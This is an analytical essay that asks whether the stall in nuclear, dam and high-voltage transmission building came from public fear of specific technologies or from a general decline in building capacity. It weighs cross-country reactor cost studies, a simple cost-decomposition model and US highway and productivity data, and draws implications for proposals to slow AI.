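# Fear or building capacity: why nuclear, hydro and transmission stalled, and what it means for slowing AI

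## The stalled industries and the two explanations

Between about 1950 and 1980, the United States began work on nearly all of its nuclear reactors and built about half of its dams and much of its high-voltage grid. Then all three kinds of construction slowed, there and in many other rich countries. One explanation is that the public came to fear a particular technology, above all nuclear power, and the rules and protests that followed made it too expensive to build. The other is that these countries generally lost the ability to approve, finance and build anything large, so reactor construction slowed along with everything else.

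The disagreement matters for AI policy because supporters of proposals to slow AI often cite nuclear power as proof that a society can stop a technology that frightens it. These proposals include a data center moratorium, which would temporarily halt permits for new data centers, usually those above a stated power demand, and compute restrictions, which would limit the chips or computing power that anyone may sell, own or use for training AI.

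Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the likely course of AI, makes that case in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors, kept tightening its rules until new plants were no longer profitable. Someone told in 1978 that no new nuclear plant would be built in the United States until 2023 might have predicted a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a police state, but none of these happened, and growth and innovation continued in other industries. Heninger calls the tendency of safety rules to tighten repeatedly and seldom loosen a regulatory ratchet, and thinks the same could happen to AI.

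The objection is that the United States also struggles to build dams, power lines and subways, even though few people are afraid of subways. If reactors stalled for the same reasons subways did, their history is evidence of a problem with American construction and provides little evidence that fear can stall an industry.

### What stopped, and what did not

Heninger qualifies the two dates in a footnote to the essay. Construction of the Shearon Harris plant began in 1978, and construction of a different reactor, Vogtle 3 in Georgia, ended in 2023. Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee was completed between those dates, in 2016, 43 years after construction began. The gap between construction starts is clearer, running from 1978 to 2013, when work began at Vogtle. Vogtle 3 and 4 are the only American reactors begun after 1978 that Heninger's longer case study, AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation*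 (2023), lists as built. In 1973 the government forecast that nuclear power would supply 55.8 percent of the country's electricity by 2000, but the share has been about 20 percent since the late 1980s.

Worldwide, builders started about 19 reactors a year from the mid-1960s through the early 1980s, but only a few a year in the 1990s and early 2000s, according to Visualizing Energy's *Global nuclear reactor construction starts and duration, 1949-2023*. Construction did not slow everywhere, though. About 60 reactors were under construction in 2024, most of them in Asia, and China accounts for more than half of recent building.

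The American dam boom ended at about the same time. Roughly half of the more than 92,000 dams in the federal inventory date from 1950 to 1979, according to the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2026). Building slowed in the 1980s, and since about 2000 Americans have removed more dams than they have built. Inside Climate News' *Can Hydropower Ride the Wave of the Energy Boom?* notes that 1985 was the last year the country added more than 1,000 megawatts of hydropower, about the output of one large reactor.

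Researchers at the United Nations University date the peak of large-dam building to the 1960s and 1970s in Asia, Europe and North America, and to the 1980s in Africa. Summaries of their 2021 study give different numbers. The World Economic Forum's *These countries have the most 'alert age' dams. Here's what it means* (2021) gives more than 1,100 new dams a year at the peak and fewer than 300 since 2000. The Water Education Foundation's *The era of building big dams draws to a close* gives 1,500 a year in the late 1970s and about 50 in 2020. By either count, the fall exceeds 70 percent. Construction still continued, and not only in poor countries. In 1994 the Los Angeles Times described enormous projects in Quebec, Canada, as well as in India. In 2025 the world added 28 gigawatts of hydropower, according to the International Hydropower Association's *Pumped Storage Additions Lead Global Hydropower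 Growth*.

High-voltage transmission is the least clear-cut of the three cases. Construction has fallen since 2013, but the best-known figures exaggerate the decline. The United States added about 1,700 miles a year of lines at 345 kilovolts or more in the early 2010s, 925 a year from 2015 to 2019 and 350 a year from 2020 to 2023, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. *Fewer New Miles*, a report by Shreve, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025) for a group that campaigns for a bigger grid, put the total at nearly 4,000 miles in 2013 and only 322 in 2024. The group, Americans for a Clean Energy Grid (2025), corrected the report two days after announcing it because federal regulators had revised their data. The correction raised the 2023 total from 55 miles to about 450 and the 2024 total from 322 to 888. With those changes, the average for 2020 to 2023 rises to roughly 450 miles a year,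 and 2024 is similar to an ordinary year in the late 2010s.

American utilities also kept building transmission lines. The Department of Energy's draft *National Transmission Needs Study* (2026), which counts new and rebuilt lines of 69 kilovolts and up, shows that utilities energized between 8,700 and 12,500 circuit-miles a year from 2016 to 2023, with no downward trend. (A mile of line carrying two circuits counts as two circuit-miles.) But two-thirds of the mileage was at 69 or 138 kilovolts, and only 4 percent was at 500 or above. The federal energy regulator's *2025 State of the Markets* (FERC, 2026) reports over 7,000 circuit-miles for 2025, which FERC staff describe as an increase, again with most projects at around 138 kilovolts. So the stall is in long, high-capacity lines. China invests at least four times as much a year in transmission as the United States does, according to *The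 Past and Present of Strategic Transmission Expansion* (2024), by Cy McGeady of the Washington think tank CSIS.

The main period of grid construction also came before 1980. Ansolabehere, Beckfield and colleagues (2024) write in *Crossed Wires*, a Harvard-led study, that Americans still rely on the overbuilding of the 1950s to the 1970s. Another edition of the report (MIT CEEPR, 2024) puts the pace of construction at about 8,000 miles a year in the 1960s and early 1970s, compared with about 3,000 now.

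The booms in nuclear, hydro and transmission ended within about a decade of one another, which suggests a single cause. Nobody has suggested that Americans feared all three technologies equally, so the timing favors the building-capacity explanation over fear. This evidence is weak, though, because several other things also changed in the 1970s.

### Definitions and rivals

Targeted dread here means strong public fear of one technology, whether or not it is justified, that leads to rules, protests or bans aimed at that technology. A reactor accident can empty whole towns, and civilian nuclear technology can help a country toward a bomb, so strict rules may be justified. Heninger thinks the fear is out of proportion, and points out in the AI Impacts case study that nuclear accidents are far more notorious than the worst dam failure, which killed about 200,000 people. That question can stay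 open here, because a rule raises the cost of a reactor whether or not it is justified.

General building capacity is a country's ability to approve, finance, manage and construct large projects of any kind. Part of it is state capacity, the skill, staff and authority a government has to carry out its decisions. Ansolabehere and colleagues found that some American power lines wait because state offices have too few people to read the applications. Another part is permitting, which includes the approvals, environmental reviews and court challenges a project must pass before and during construction. A veto point is a body or procedure that can stop or delay a project, such as a county board, a regulator, a court or a referendum.

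Five other explanations belong to neither camp, and any of them could produce a stall that looks like fear or incapacity.

Slower growth in electricity demand is the simplest explanation. Utilities that had planned for endless growth no longer needed the plants. The Institute for Progress' *How to Save America's Transmission System* gives a related explanation that starts with supply. Bigger and more efficient power stations cut the real price of electricity by nearly 60 percent between 1945 and 1965, but then efficiency peaked and the strategy of growing and building stopped working. Demand cannot fully explain the slowdown in power lines, however. According to undated Energy Department figures in the Sun Journal, electricity demand had risen 25 percent since 1990, while construction of transmission facilities had fallen 30 percent.

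Delays added much more to a plant's cost when interest rates were high, because a builder pays interest for years before the plant sells any electricity. If spending is spread evenly over construction, interest adds about 13 percent to the construction cost of a five-year project at a 5 percent rate, and about two-thirds to that of a ten-year project at 10 percent.

Cheap gas matters mostly for recent decades. Heninger estimates that under better regulation, American nuclear power might cost $20 per megawatt-hour less than coal, but only about the same as gas. Even then, a utility near a gas pipeline would have had little reason to order a reactor.

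For dams, geography is a rival explanation. Penn State's *The Future of Dams* attributes the American slowdown mainly to the fact that the best sites already have dams, and also to opposition from environmental groups. Developers' current proposals fit that account. Most of the projects in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *US Hydropower Development Pipeline Map 2026* (2026) would add turbines to existing dams, and few would dam a new stretch of river.

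Competitors also lobby against new long-distance lines, which bring cheap power into territories where the local utility and its generators have been selling more expensive power. Ansolabehere and colleagues conclude from their interviews that utilities use their position in regional planning bodies to hinder newcomers. These utilities may cite public concern even when nobody is frightened. Existing utilities built 98 percent of the circuit-miles that the Department of Energy counted for 2016 to 2024, which is consistent with successful lobbying but also with newcomers having no advantage in the business.

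### A test in symbols

A dated series cannot separate these causes, because most of them moved at the same time. Comparison across countries and technologies can do better. Take a plant's overnight cost, which is its construction cost per kilowatt without interest, as if the plant went up in one night. For a plant of technology *t* in country *c*, write

log cost(*c*, *t*) = *a*(*c*) + *b*(*t*) + *g*(*c*, *t*) + *e*

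The country effect *a* raises or lowers the cost of everything that country *c* builds. The technology effect *b* does the same for every plant of type *t*, in any country. The interaction effect *g* is the additional effect specific to that technology in that country. The error *e* covers anything specific to one plant, such as bad ground or a bankrupt contractor. The effects add on a logarithmic scale, so an effect of log 2 doubles the cost. The same equation works for lead time (the years from the start of construction to operation) and, with small changes, for cost overrun (the percentage by which the final cost exceeds the estimate at approval).

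Here is an example with invented numbers, on the assumption that nobody in either country dreads coal plants.

| Overnight cost per kilowatt (invented) | Coal plant | Reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Unfearful country | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Fearful country | $1,500 | $9,000 |

Coal plants cost 1.5 times as much in the fearful country, so the difference between the two country effects is log 1.5. In the unfearful country a reactor costs twice as much as a coal plant, so the technology effect is log 2. If these were the only effects, a reactor in the fearful country would cost $1,000 × 1.5 × 2, or $3,000. It actually costs $9,000, and the remaining factor of three is the interaction. In natural logarithms, the country difference is 0.41, the technology effect is 0.69 and the interaction is 1.10. They sum to 2.20, the logarithm of the ninefold gap between the cheapest plant and the most expensive.

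Now suppose coal plants in the fearful country cost $4,500, while its reactors still cost $9,000 and its citizens are just as afraid. A reactor then costs twice as much as a coal plant in both countries, so the interaction vanishes. The fearful country pays 4.5 times as much as the other for either kind of plant. This is a large country effect, and it points to general building capacity. Someone who looked only at the $9,000 reactor could not tell this case from the previous one.

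A large technology effect without an interaction is harder to interpret. Suppose reactors cost $9,000 and coal plants $1,000 in both countries. The reason may simply be that reactors are hard to build. Large dams show that a technology can perform badly almost everywhere for reasons other than dread. *Should we build more large dams?*, a 2014 study of 245 dams in 65 countries, found that most cost too much and took too long to repay the investment, as its sequel *Big is Fragile* (2016) recounts. But a fear that every country shares, or strict rules that regulators copy from one another, would also show up as a technology effect. Heninger suspects something like this, since American regulation seems to have slowed nuclear research around the world. The lack of an interaction therefore does not rule out dread as a cause.

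The interaction is still the best sign of targeted dread, because neither an inefficient construction industry nor a difficult technology can alone make reactors disproportionately expensive in one country and not in another. But other causes can produce the same pattern. A country that has built no reactor for 30 years has lost its nuclear welders and suppliers, even if it builds coal plants well. A weak state may manage a simple project and fail at a complicated one. The comparison also needs several plants in each cell of the table, because with only one, nobody can tell *g* from *e*. An interaction is therefore a reason to look for evidence that fear raised costs, such as rules that apply only to reactors or delays that begin after an accident.

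### When fear works through general procedures

That path often leads through procedures that aren't specific to any technology. After the Midwest's grid operator approved a $30 billion set of power lines in 2024, McGeady of CSIS explains, opponents could still protest to federal regulators over who pays, contest the route before each state's utility commission, and then fight the state and federal permits, in court if necessary. A frightened public can use any of these steps to try to block a project, and so can a farmer who dislikes pylons or a utility that dislikes competition. Shreve and colleagues describe a line from Iowa to Wisconsin that the grid operator approved in 2011 but that wasn't completed until 2024, after years of litigation over a wildlife refuge.

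When fear acts this way, the effects of the two causes multiply. Suppose every plant takes five years to build and each legal challenge adds a year. Opponents challenge the approval at 5 percent of veto points for an ordinary plant and at 50 percent for a plant they fear. In a country with two veto points, the expected delay is 0.1 years for the ordinary plant and one year for the feared one, so they take 5.1 and 6 years in total. In a country with 20 veto points, the expected delays are one year and ten years, so the plants take 6 and 15 years. Fear alone lengthens the project by 18 percent, as do the extra veto points alone, but together they nearly triple it.

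The public is equally afraid in both of these countries, yet the comparison shows a large interaction. It correctly shows that fear matters, but not that the difference between the countries lies in their procedures. Fear's share of the ten-year delay also has no single value. Removing the fear cuts the delay to one year, and so does removing 18 of the 20 veto points, so each cause accounts for nine-tenths of the delay.

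The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reactor rules apply only to nuclear plants, so delay there is better evidence of fear than delay in an ordinary court. But Heninger's AI Impacts case study does not settle why the rules kept getting stricter. Anti-nuclear activists may have pursued strict rules as a strategy, or the commission may have had no incentive to see plants built, in which case part of the cause was ordinary bureaucratic design.

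Each prediction below is for one explanation acting alone. In a country where fear has worked through general veto points, we should find evidence for both.

| Kind of evidence | Targeted dread | General building capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor costs across countries | Highest where the public is most afraid | Highest where all large projects are expensive |
| Reactors against other projects in one country | Reactors do unusually badly | Dams, lines and subways do as badly |
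| Cost accounts | New safety rules explain most of the increase | Poor management and low productivity explain most of it |
| Building after accidents | Starts fall soon after an accident | Starts follow their earlier trend |
| Surveys and experiments | People single out reactors | People resist any large project nearby |
| Licensing and court records for dams and lines | Projects that few people fear pass easily | They stall too |
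| National histories | Bans stop plants that the country could build | Plants run late despite firm political support |

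## Reactor costs compared across countries

A handful of companies designed most of the world's reactors, and many countries built versions of the same few designs. Researchers can therefore compare costs across countries while holding the technology roughly constant. But a gap in reactor costs combines differences in the cost of building anything in each country with differences specific to reactors, so it cannot show whether coal plants and subways also cost more in the expensive country.

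### Seven countries

For years, nearly everything economists knew about reactor costs came from the United States and France in the 1970s and 1980s. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected overnight costs for a much wider group of reactors. The data cover 349 reactors in the United States, France, Canada, West Germany, Japan, India and South Korea, or 58 percent of all reactors ever built, according to a summary of the same title published by their sponsor, the Breakthrough Institute, which favors nuclear power. Lovering and colleagues concluded that nuclear technology has no built-in tendency to become more expensive.

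The United States has the worst record of the seven countries. *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke 2026) reports costs, in 2010 dollars, of about $1,000 per kilowatt in the 1960s and up to nearly $11,000 for plants completed after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Reactors under construction at the time of the accident had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants, though costs were already climbing. *Nuclear Power in the Context of Climate Change* (Kemp and Van Doren 2022) reports a 190 percent increase across the 48 reactors that utilities began between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the accident. There were exceptions after the accident, such as St. Lucie 2 in Florida, which took six years to build and cost $3,100 per kilowatt.

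Costs rose more slowly in France, which built its 900-megawatt reactors in long series. Each reactor usually took 65 to 90 months to build, and costs increased only modestly within a series.

Japan's first reactors were tiny or imported, and very expensive. One 10-megawatt unit cost about $12,400 per kilowatt. Costs fell to between $1,300 and $2,400 for reactors begun through the late 1970s, then rose to between $2,200 and $5,700 for those begun from the 1980s to 2004. Whether this counts as a success depends on which reactors the comparison starts with. Nordhaus lists Japan among the countries with stable or declining costs in the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, but Lovering listed it among those with rising costs in *A Conversation with Jessica Lovering*, an interview with Reimers (2016).

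South Korea is the clearest case of falling costs. Its first commercial reactor, an American design begun in 1972, cost about $3,500 per kilowatt. The cheapest pair, begun in 1997, cost $1,690. The larger reactors that followed cost more, at $1,762 to $2,061, and took longer to build, partly because of a scandal over falsified certificates for parts. The newest reactors in the data still cost about 40 percent less than the first. A single state-owned company designs, builds and runs them all.

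Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, advised readers to ignore the study altogether. They objected that overnight cost leaves out interest. Lovering told Reimers that financing differs so much between countries that including it would hide the differences in construction costs. Leaving out interest makes American plants look less expensive relative to those in countries that built faster. At a 5 percent rate, with spending spread evenly, interest adds about 12 percent to the cost of a plant built in four and a half years, as was typical in South Korea, but 43 percent to one that takes 14 years, as many American plants of the late 1970s did. Including interest would therefore raise the cost of the slower plant relative to the faster one by more than a quarter.

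The objections to the data are harder to answer. Lovering and colleagues had not released their figures when the critics wrote, though the Breakthrough Institute later posted them. The South Korean costs came from the country's nuclear utility, and no independent body had audited them. Koomey and colleagues also pointed out that South Korea was the only one of the seven countries where costs appeared to fall in the modern era. The early American declines came from demonstration plants and fixed-price "turnkey" projects, which are weak evidence for the cost of a 1,000-megawatt reactor begun after 1970. So in 2016 the case that modern reactors can get cheaper depended on South Korea's unaudited cost figures.

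In *Apples and oranges*, Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017) replied that the critics had confused trends in actual costs with the gap between estimated and final costs. If a country's estimates are always too low, it can overrun every budget while its actual costs stay flat. Koomey and colleagues agree with them that cost trends depend on each country's institutions and that nuclear power has no single worldwide trend.

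### France and the value of repetition

*The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (Grubler, 2010) calls the French program arguably the most successful in any industrialized country and credits its success to central decision-making, standard designs and stable regulation. Yet costs rose as France gained experience. Grubler estimates that reactors finished after 1990 cost about 3.5 times as much per kilowatt, after inflation, as those of 1974.

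Economists usually express such trends as a learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls each time the number of plants built doubles. If cost is proportional to *n* raised to the power *β*, where *n* is the number of plants built so far, each doubling multiplies the cost by 2 to the power *β*. A *β* of −0.32, for example, gives a learning rate of 20 percent. Grubler's estimate for France was minus 38 percent, meaning that each doubling raised costs by 38 percent.

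Two years later the French Court of Auditors published construction costs from the utility's accounts. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2015) used these figures to rework the cost history in *Revisiting the Cost Escalation Curse of Nuclear Power*, and found a smaller increase than Grubler had. An earlier summary of their work gives the increase as a factor of about 1.5 between the first unit and the last. They explain that Grubler had relied on estimates because the centralized program did not make its actual costs public.

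Grubler and his co-authors did not accept the auditors' numbers either. The reply by Koomey and colleagues says the auditors omitted €10 billion of engineering, labor and pre-operating costs from the reported total of €73 billion. Including these costs would raise the level of French costs but not necessarily change the trend. If they were spread evenly, every reactor cost about 14 percent more than reported, and costs still rose by a factor of 1.5. The increase would be steeper only if a disproportionate share of the omitted costs came from the later reactors. The lower estimate seems better, though it also shows costs rising.

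Escobar Rangel and Lévêque also found that costs fell when France repeated the same type of reactor. The increase came from moving to bigger types. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel (2015) estimated costs and lead times together for France and the United States. They found that costs fell with experience only where the same architect-engineer, the firm that designs the plant around the reactor, built the same model again. Each doubling of the number built cut costs by about 10 percent, so an eighth identical plant would cost roughly 27 percent less than the first.

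American utilities rarely got that benefit. They bought from four reactor vendors and had about 20 architect-engineers customize the designs, while France had one vendor and one national utility that did its own engineering. The two industries were organized this way before most people had an opinion about reactors. But Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel also found, according to Kemp and Van Doren, that safety rules introduced after Three Mile Island forced vendors to change their designs. So fear could also have made American plants less standardized.

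### China

The most important evidence since that dispute comes from China, which had 58 operating reactors in 2024 and has been approving about ten more a year. *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025), a commentary in *Nature*, compiled the construction costs of Chinese plants and found that costs had halved by the early 2000s and then stayed roughly level. Between the 1960s and the 2000s, costs had risen about tenfold in the United States and at least doubled in France. Chinese reactors usually take five to six years to build, about half as long as French or American ones.

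Liu said in *Breaking the Cost Escalation Curse on Nuclear Power*, a talk at Harvard, that the group collected cost data from interviews, Chinese news stories, industry reports, statistical yearbooks and the environmental assessments that owners must file before a plant is built and before it operates. These sources usually give the total investment in a project. The group used final costs where it could, subtracted interest at an assumed 3.5 percent over the construction period, adjusted for inflation to 2020 prices and converted the result to dollars. Most plants have two nearly identical units, and the group assigned both the same cost per kilowatt.

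Liu puts current Chinese costs at $1,800 to $2,500 per kilowatt. In the talk, the American comparison was Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, at about $15,000. That looks too high for an overnight cost, which excludes interest. It is close to Vogtle's full bill of about $35 billion, including interest, divided by its capacity. Pielke gives an overnight cost of $10,800 in 2023 dollars. The French figure was too low. Liu and colleagues showed Flamanville 3, France's newest reactor, at $4,000 per kilowatt, and later explained that they had meant "more than $4,000" and that French auditors had since put it above $10,000. With both corrections, a new reactor costs about five times as much in the United States or France as in China.

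Liu and colleagues credit domestic suppliers above all. China first bought foreign reactors and made the simpler parts itself, then moved on to making reactor cores and other safety-critical components. Some Chinese-made tubes, cranes and pumps cost half as much as imports, and plants with a higher share of domestic content were cheaper. Stable regulation, standard designs, cheap state loans and a guaranteed market also helped. In the talk, Liu was skeptical that experience itself had done much. Construction firms built the concrete and steel structure faster as they gained experience, but installation firms got slower at fitting the equipment, which kept changing and getting more complicated. The second unit at a site was built no faster than the first.

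The link between domestic content and cost is less conclusive than it looks, because China's share of domestic parts rose over the same decades as its experience and its number of trained workers, and any of these could have lowered costs. Cheap labor also explains part of the difference. Kemp and Van Doren cite an MIT estimate that nuclear construction labor in China costs less than 20 percent of the American rate, compared with 50 to 60 percent in South Korea and 60 to 80 percent in France. Low wages make coal plants cheaper too, so they are part of the country effect. They can't explain why Flamanville in France cost about as much as Vogtle in Georgia, since French labor rates are lower than American ones.

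Nobody outside the industry has audited the Chinese cost figures, and Liu thinks such audits are practically impossible to get in any country. Estimates of the overrun differ even for the well-documented Taishan plant. Kemp and Van Doren put it at 40 percent, while the totals Liu quotes imply 70 percent. Liu and colleagues also warn that exchange rates and inflation make direct comparisons between countries risky. If state-owned suppliers sold parts below cost, readers could not tell from the published totals.

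The interest assumption matters less, since doubling the assumed rate to 7 percent would lower the estimated overnight cost of a plant built in five and a half years by about 9 percent. None of these problems seems large enough to explain a fivefold gap, and the construction dates, which are much easier to check, also show that China builds quickly. The claim that costs have stayed exactly level for 20 years is less well supported.

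### The same design in different places

China and Western countries built a few of the same reactor designs at about the same time, which allows a closer comparison. Westinghouse's AP1000, an American design, cost over $8 billion for two reactors at Sanmen in China and about $35 billion for two at Vogtle in the United States. Vogtle's total is more than four times Sanmen's, though the two figures come from different accounts and years.

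China had trouble with the AP1000 too. Sanmen opened four years late at more than double its projected cost, and China has since decided against building more AP1000s. The EPR, a large French-German design, has a similar record. At Taishan it was five years late. In Finland, Olkiluoto 3 was 13 years late and cost more than twice the original estimate. By 2022, Flamanville 3 was at least 12 years late and its cost had tripled. Kemp and Van Doren conclude that the designs themselves were part of the problem, since even experienced builders struggled with them.

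Reactor builders also lose some of their cost advantage abroad. The Hualong One, a modern Chinese design, costs about $2,000 per kilowatt in China and twice that in Pakistan, according to Liu. South Korea's four reactors at Barakah in the United Arab Emirates averaged about $4,230 per kilowatt by a 2022 estimate, compared with about $2,800 for recent ones in South Korea. Barakah's fourth unit cost less than half as much as its first, so repetition seems to have helped. Public fear does not appear as a reason for the higher cost in any of the accounts of these two projects. A shortage of local suppliers is a more likely cause, and it would have raised costs even with full public support.

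### Local governments and delay

If fear works through veto points, as the first section suggested, reactors should take longer in countries where local and regional governments have more power. *Global Divergence in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Benson 2022, *Nuclear Technology*) tested this using lead times, because cost data are so unreliable, and left out periods when work stopped completely. Lead times averaged 7.4 years worldwide and 5.5 years in East Asia, where they also varied much less.

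Benson first estimated how long each reactor would take in an average country, given the reactor's size, cooling system and other design features. Reactors in decentralized countries took longer than these estimates, although those countries did not pick slower designs. A one-standard-deviation increase in the power of regional governments was associated with a 9.5 percent longer lead time, or about eight months for a typical large reactor. Reactors in federal countries took 22.6 percent longer than those in unitary ones.

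The association disappeared when Benson compared only reactors of the same model, which is a serious weakness in the result. Most models exist in one country or a few similar ones, so this test had little variation to work with. It may have missed a real effect, or the original result may have come from safety features that the data did not record. India is also hard to reconcile with the result, because it is one of the more decentralized countries in the data yet steadily reduced the time it needed to build its own heavy-water reactors.

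Even if the effect is real, it is too small to explain the American record by itself. The gap in decentralization between the United States and Finland in the 1970s was about three standard deviations, which implies a lead time roughly 30 percent longer. American lead times rose from 40–60 months for plants completed in the 1960s to 150–200 months by the late 1970s. The United States was federal throughout, so federalism alone can't account for the change. Federalism and growing opposition together could, but Benson had no measure of how strongly people opposed each plant and assumed that opposition existed everywhere.

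The Diablo Canyon plant in California illustrates the combination of a fear specific to reactors and a state that gave activists many places to act on it. Its builders had effectively finished by 1973, five years after they started, but it did not begin commercial operation until 1985, after major earthquake-proofing. Activists worried about earthquakes had used state agencies to demand information from the utility and press for stricter scrutiny.

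### Why low costs do not settle the matter

South Korea and China are good evidence that reactors need not keep getting more expensive, but they are less useful for explaining why American reactors did. South Korea started its program under a military dictatorship and ran it through a single state company. China has powerful state builders and gives opponents little room to interfere. In both countries, the conditions that made reactors hard to stop also made them easier to build, so low costs could reflect either weak opposition or strong building capacity.

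One Korean episode at least allows a comparison within a single country as its politics changed. After reforms gave local governments more power, Yonggwang County canceled the construction permits for new reactors and delayed work due to start in December 1995. South Korea could still build reactors, but local opponents had gained a way to block them.

Cost data also have a selection problem, because they include only the reactors that were built. In Japan, local resistance defeated close to half of the attempts to find a site, according to research that Benson cites. Utilities withdrew from hostile towns and built in those that had agreed, often after generous payments. Construction then took an average of 4.7 years, among the fastest in the world. Judging by construction times alone, Japan would seem to have had little opposition. Fear can also stop plants in countries that build them cheaply.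 China bans inland reactors, and South Korea for a time had a policy of phasing out nuclear power.

*The effect of economic growth, oil prices, and the benefits of reactor standardization* (Csereklyei, Thurner and colleagues, 2016) found that countries with higher incomes and faster expected growth completed reactors sooner. It treats income as a sign of national capacity, and on that reading the finding supports the building-capacity explanation. But fast growth also gives utilities a reason to hurry, whatever their skill, and the United States built slowly despite being rich.

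France is more informative than any of these, because it had strong central control without much lasting protest. The government used police, expropriation and secrecy against opponents, the movement faded, and with few exceptions the state built reactors where it had planned to. Costs still rose by about half, and average lead times grew from 6.2 years for reactors begun before 1980 to 9.0 years for later ones. Liu agrees with the French research that costs were steady within each reactor model and jumped when the country adopted a new one. The state utility and its supplier started with a proven Westinghouse design, then developed larger, more complicated French versions.

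Fear may have contributed to this, since some of the extra complexity was for safety. France also had many reactors under construction when Chernobyl exploded in 1986. Lovering told Reimers that a standard design let engineers apply the same few fixes at every plant, while American engineers after Three Mile Island had to improvise at each one. Similar safety demands therefore cost France less, so its building capacity reduced the expense of responding to fear.

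Flamanville 3 is a different sort of failure. Although France had already built more than 50 reactors, the builders poured concrete and made welds that did not meet the specifications, and investigators found weak steel from a forge that may have falsified its records for 40 years.

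## Reactors compared with other projects in the same country

If French builders made the same mistakes on subways as on the Flamanville reactor, those mistakes would be evidence about French construction rather than nuclear power. Likewise, if costs also rose for American highways, subways and coal plants, fear of reactors can explain only part of the increase in reactor costs.

### Interstate highways

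The American interstate system makes a good comparison because its length and design standards changed little after 1956, so a mile built in 1985 did much the same job as one built in 1960. *Infrastructure Costs* (Brooks and Liscow, 2021) matched each state's spending on new interstates with the miles it opened. In 2016 dollars, a mile cost about $8.5 million in 1958–1963 and about three times as much by the mid-1980s.

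The increase hardly changed when Brooks and Liscow adjusted for slope, water and population density, so it did not arise simply because states left the hardest miles until last. Brooks and Liscow also cite historians who found that states tended to start with congested corridors, where building was more difficult.

Higher wages explain very little of the increase. After the adjustment for geography, miles opened from 1970 onward cost $5.9 million more than earlier ones, and changes in construction pay account for a statistically insignificant $0.35 million of that. Materials prices barely rose after inflation. Land was a small part of the cost, since land purchases and preliminary engineering together never exceeded 28 percent of spending in any year. States must therefore have used more labor and materials per mile. For example, the share of miles with an elevated section rose by 28 percent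 after 1970, routes became more winding, and builders began putting up noise walls.

Brooks and Liscow think the best explanation is "citizen voice", their term for the laws, court rulings and organized groups that gave residents more influence over public projects. They count at least 11 such federal laws from the late 1960s to the mid-1970s. The best known, the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, requires an environmental review of projects with significant federal funding. In 1971 the Supreme Court also made it easier to sue federal agencies over their decisions. Reviews and lawsuits cost little compared with construction, so Brooks and Liscow suspect that the main expense was the concessions residents won through them.

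Michigan built the first section of Interstate 696, in suburban Detroit, in the 1960s without much resistance. A later section, finished in the 1980s, would have split a largely Jewish community, and residents fought it for decades. The compromise put the whole section below ground level and covered parts of it with three plazas, each 700 feet long. The state also agreed to noise walls, a network of footpaths and a rabbi as a consultant. The section cost three times as much as the first one.

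The statistical evidence that citizen voice raised costs is weaker than the evidence that costs rose. Before 1970, interstates in richer areas cost no more than those in poorer ones. By the late 1970s, an extra $9,000 of median family income was associated with an extra $7.3 million in cost per mile, as one would expect if richer residents had gained new ways to use their money. In one test, growth in land-use lawsuits accounts for 38 percent of the cost increase. But lawsuits, incomes and home values all rose together, and Brooks and Liscow call the argument speculative. Richer people may simply be willing to pay more for quieter roads, although the federal government covered 90 percent of the bill.

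Highway costs kept rising after the interstates were mostly finished. Mehrotra, Turner and Uribe (2024), in *Does the US have an infrastructure cost problem?*, found that the price of a new lane-mile at least doubled between 1994 and 2008. Their data did not support three common explanations: a shift toward building in cities, more union labor, or more construction in environmentally sensitive areas. The finding about sensitive areas is some evidence against environmental rules as the main cause, at least in those years. Mehrotra and colleagues suspect that planners were adding unnecessary features and consider a change in the politics of planning a natural explanation.

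Highway costs give a rough measure of how much harder it became to build anything in the United States. Reactor costs rose about tenfold between the 1960s and the 2000s, and highway costs tripled between the 1960s and the 1980s. If whatever tripled the cost of highways also tripled the cost of reactors, a further increase of about 3.3 times was specific to reactors. That assumption may be wrong, because the demands that led builders to put roads in trenches might add less to the cost of a reactor, or much more.

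The timing is firmer evidence. Brooks and Liscow looked for the year when highway costs began rising faster and found a statistically significant change only in 1969 or 1970. That was nine or ten years before the Three Mile Island accident, and reactor costs were also climbing by then. Residents who fought highways objected to noise, demolition and divided neighborhoods, and they used some of the same laws and courts as reactor opponents.

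### Construction productivity

When an industry gets less done per worker, its projects cost more, whether or not people fear them. In the United States, value added per construction worker was about 40 percent lower in 2020 than in 1970 (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2022, *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector*). Until the late 1960s, it had been growing faster than in the economy as a whole. In manufacturing, labor productivity rose more than ninefold between 1950 and 2020.

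The size of the decline in construction productivity depends on the price index used. Statisticians measure construction output by dividing its dollar value by an index of construction prices, which has risen 5.5 percent a year since 1970, compared with 3.4 percent for prices in general. When Goolsbee and Syverson used the general index instead, construction productivity grew almost as fast as productivity elsewhere. If the construction index doesn't fully account for extras like the plazas over Interstate 696, it exaggerates the decline.

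Goolsbee and Syverson avoided the problem by counting houses. Builders completed about 2.6 single-family houses per employee each year in the early 1990s and about 2.4 in the late 2010s. The houses also got bigger, so the floor area built per employee grew by about 0.5 percent a year, only a quarter of the growth in productivity across the economy. The stagnation therefore seems real, but a fall of exactly 40 percent is less certain.

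Taken at face value, a 40 percent fall means that a job that needed three workers in 1970 now needs five. Even if every part of a reactor's cost had also risen by two-thirds, that would account for only about 22 percent of the tenfold increase, again on a logarithmic scale. The 22 percent can't be added to the highway estimate, because inefficient crews are presumably one reason highways cost more.

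Construction productivity also explains little of the gap in reactor costs between countries. Output per construction worker fell between 1996 and 2019 in 16 of the 29 countries for which Goolsbee and Syverson had data. A decline this common could help explain why construction slowed in many countries at once, but not why a reactor costs four times as much in Georgia as in South Korea.

### Countries that build cheap subways

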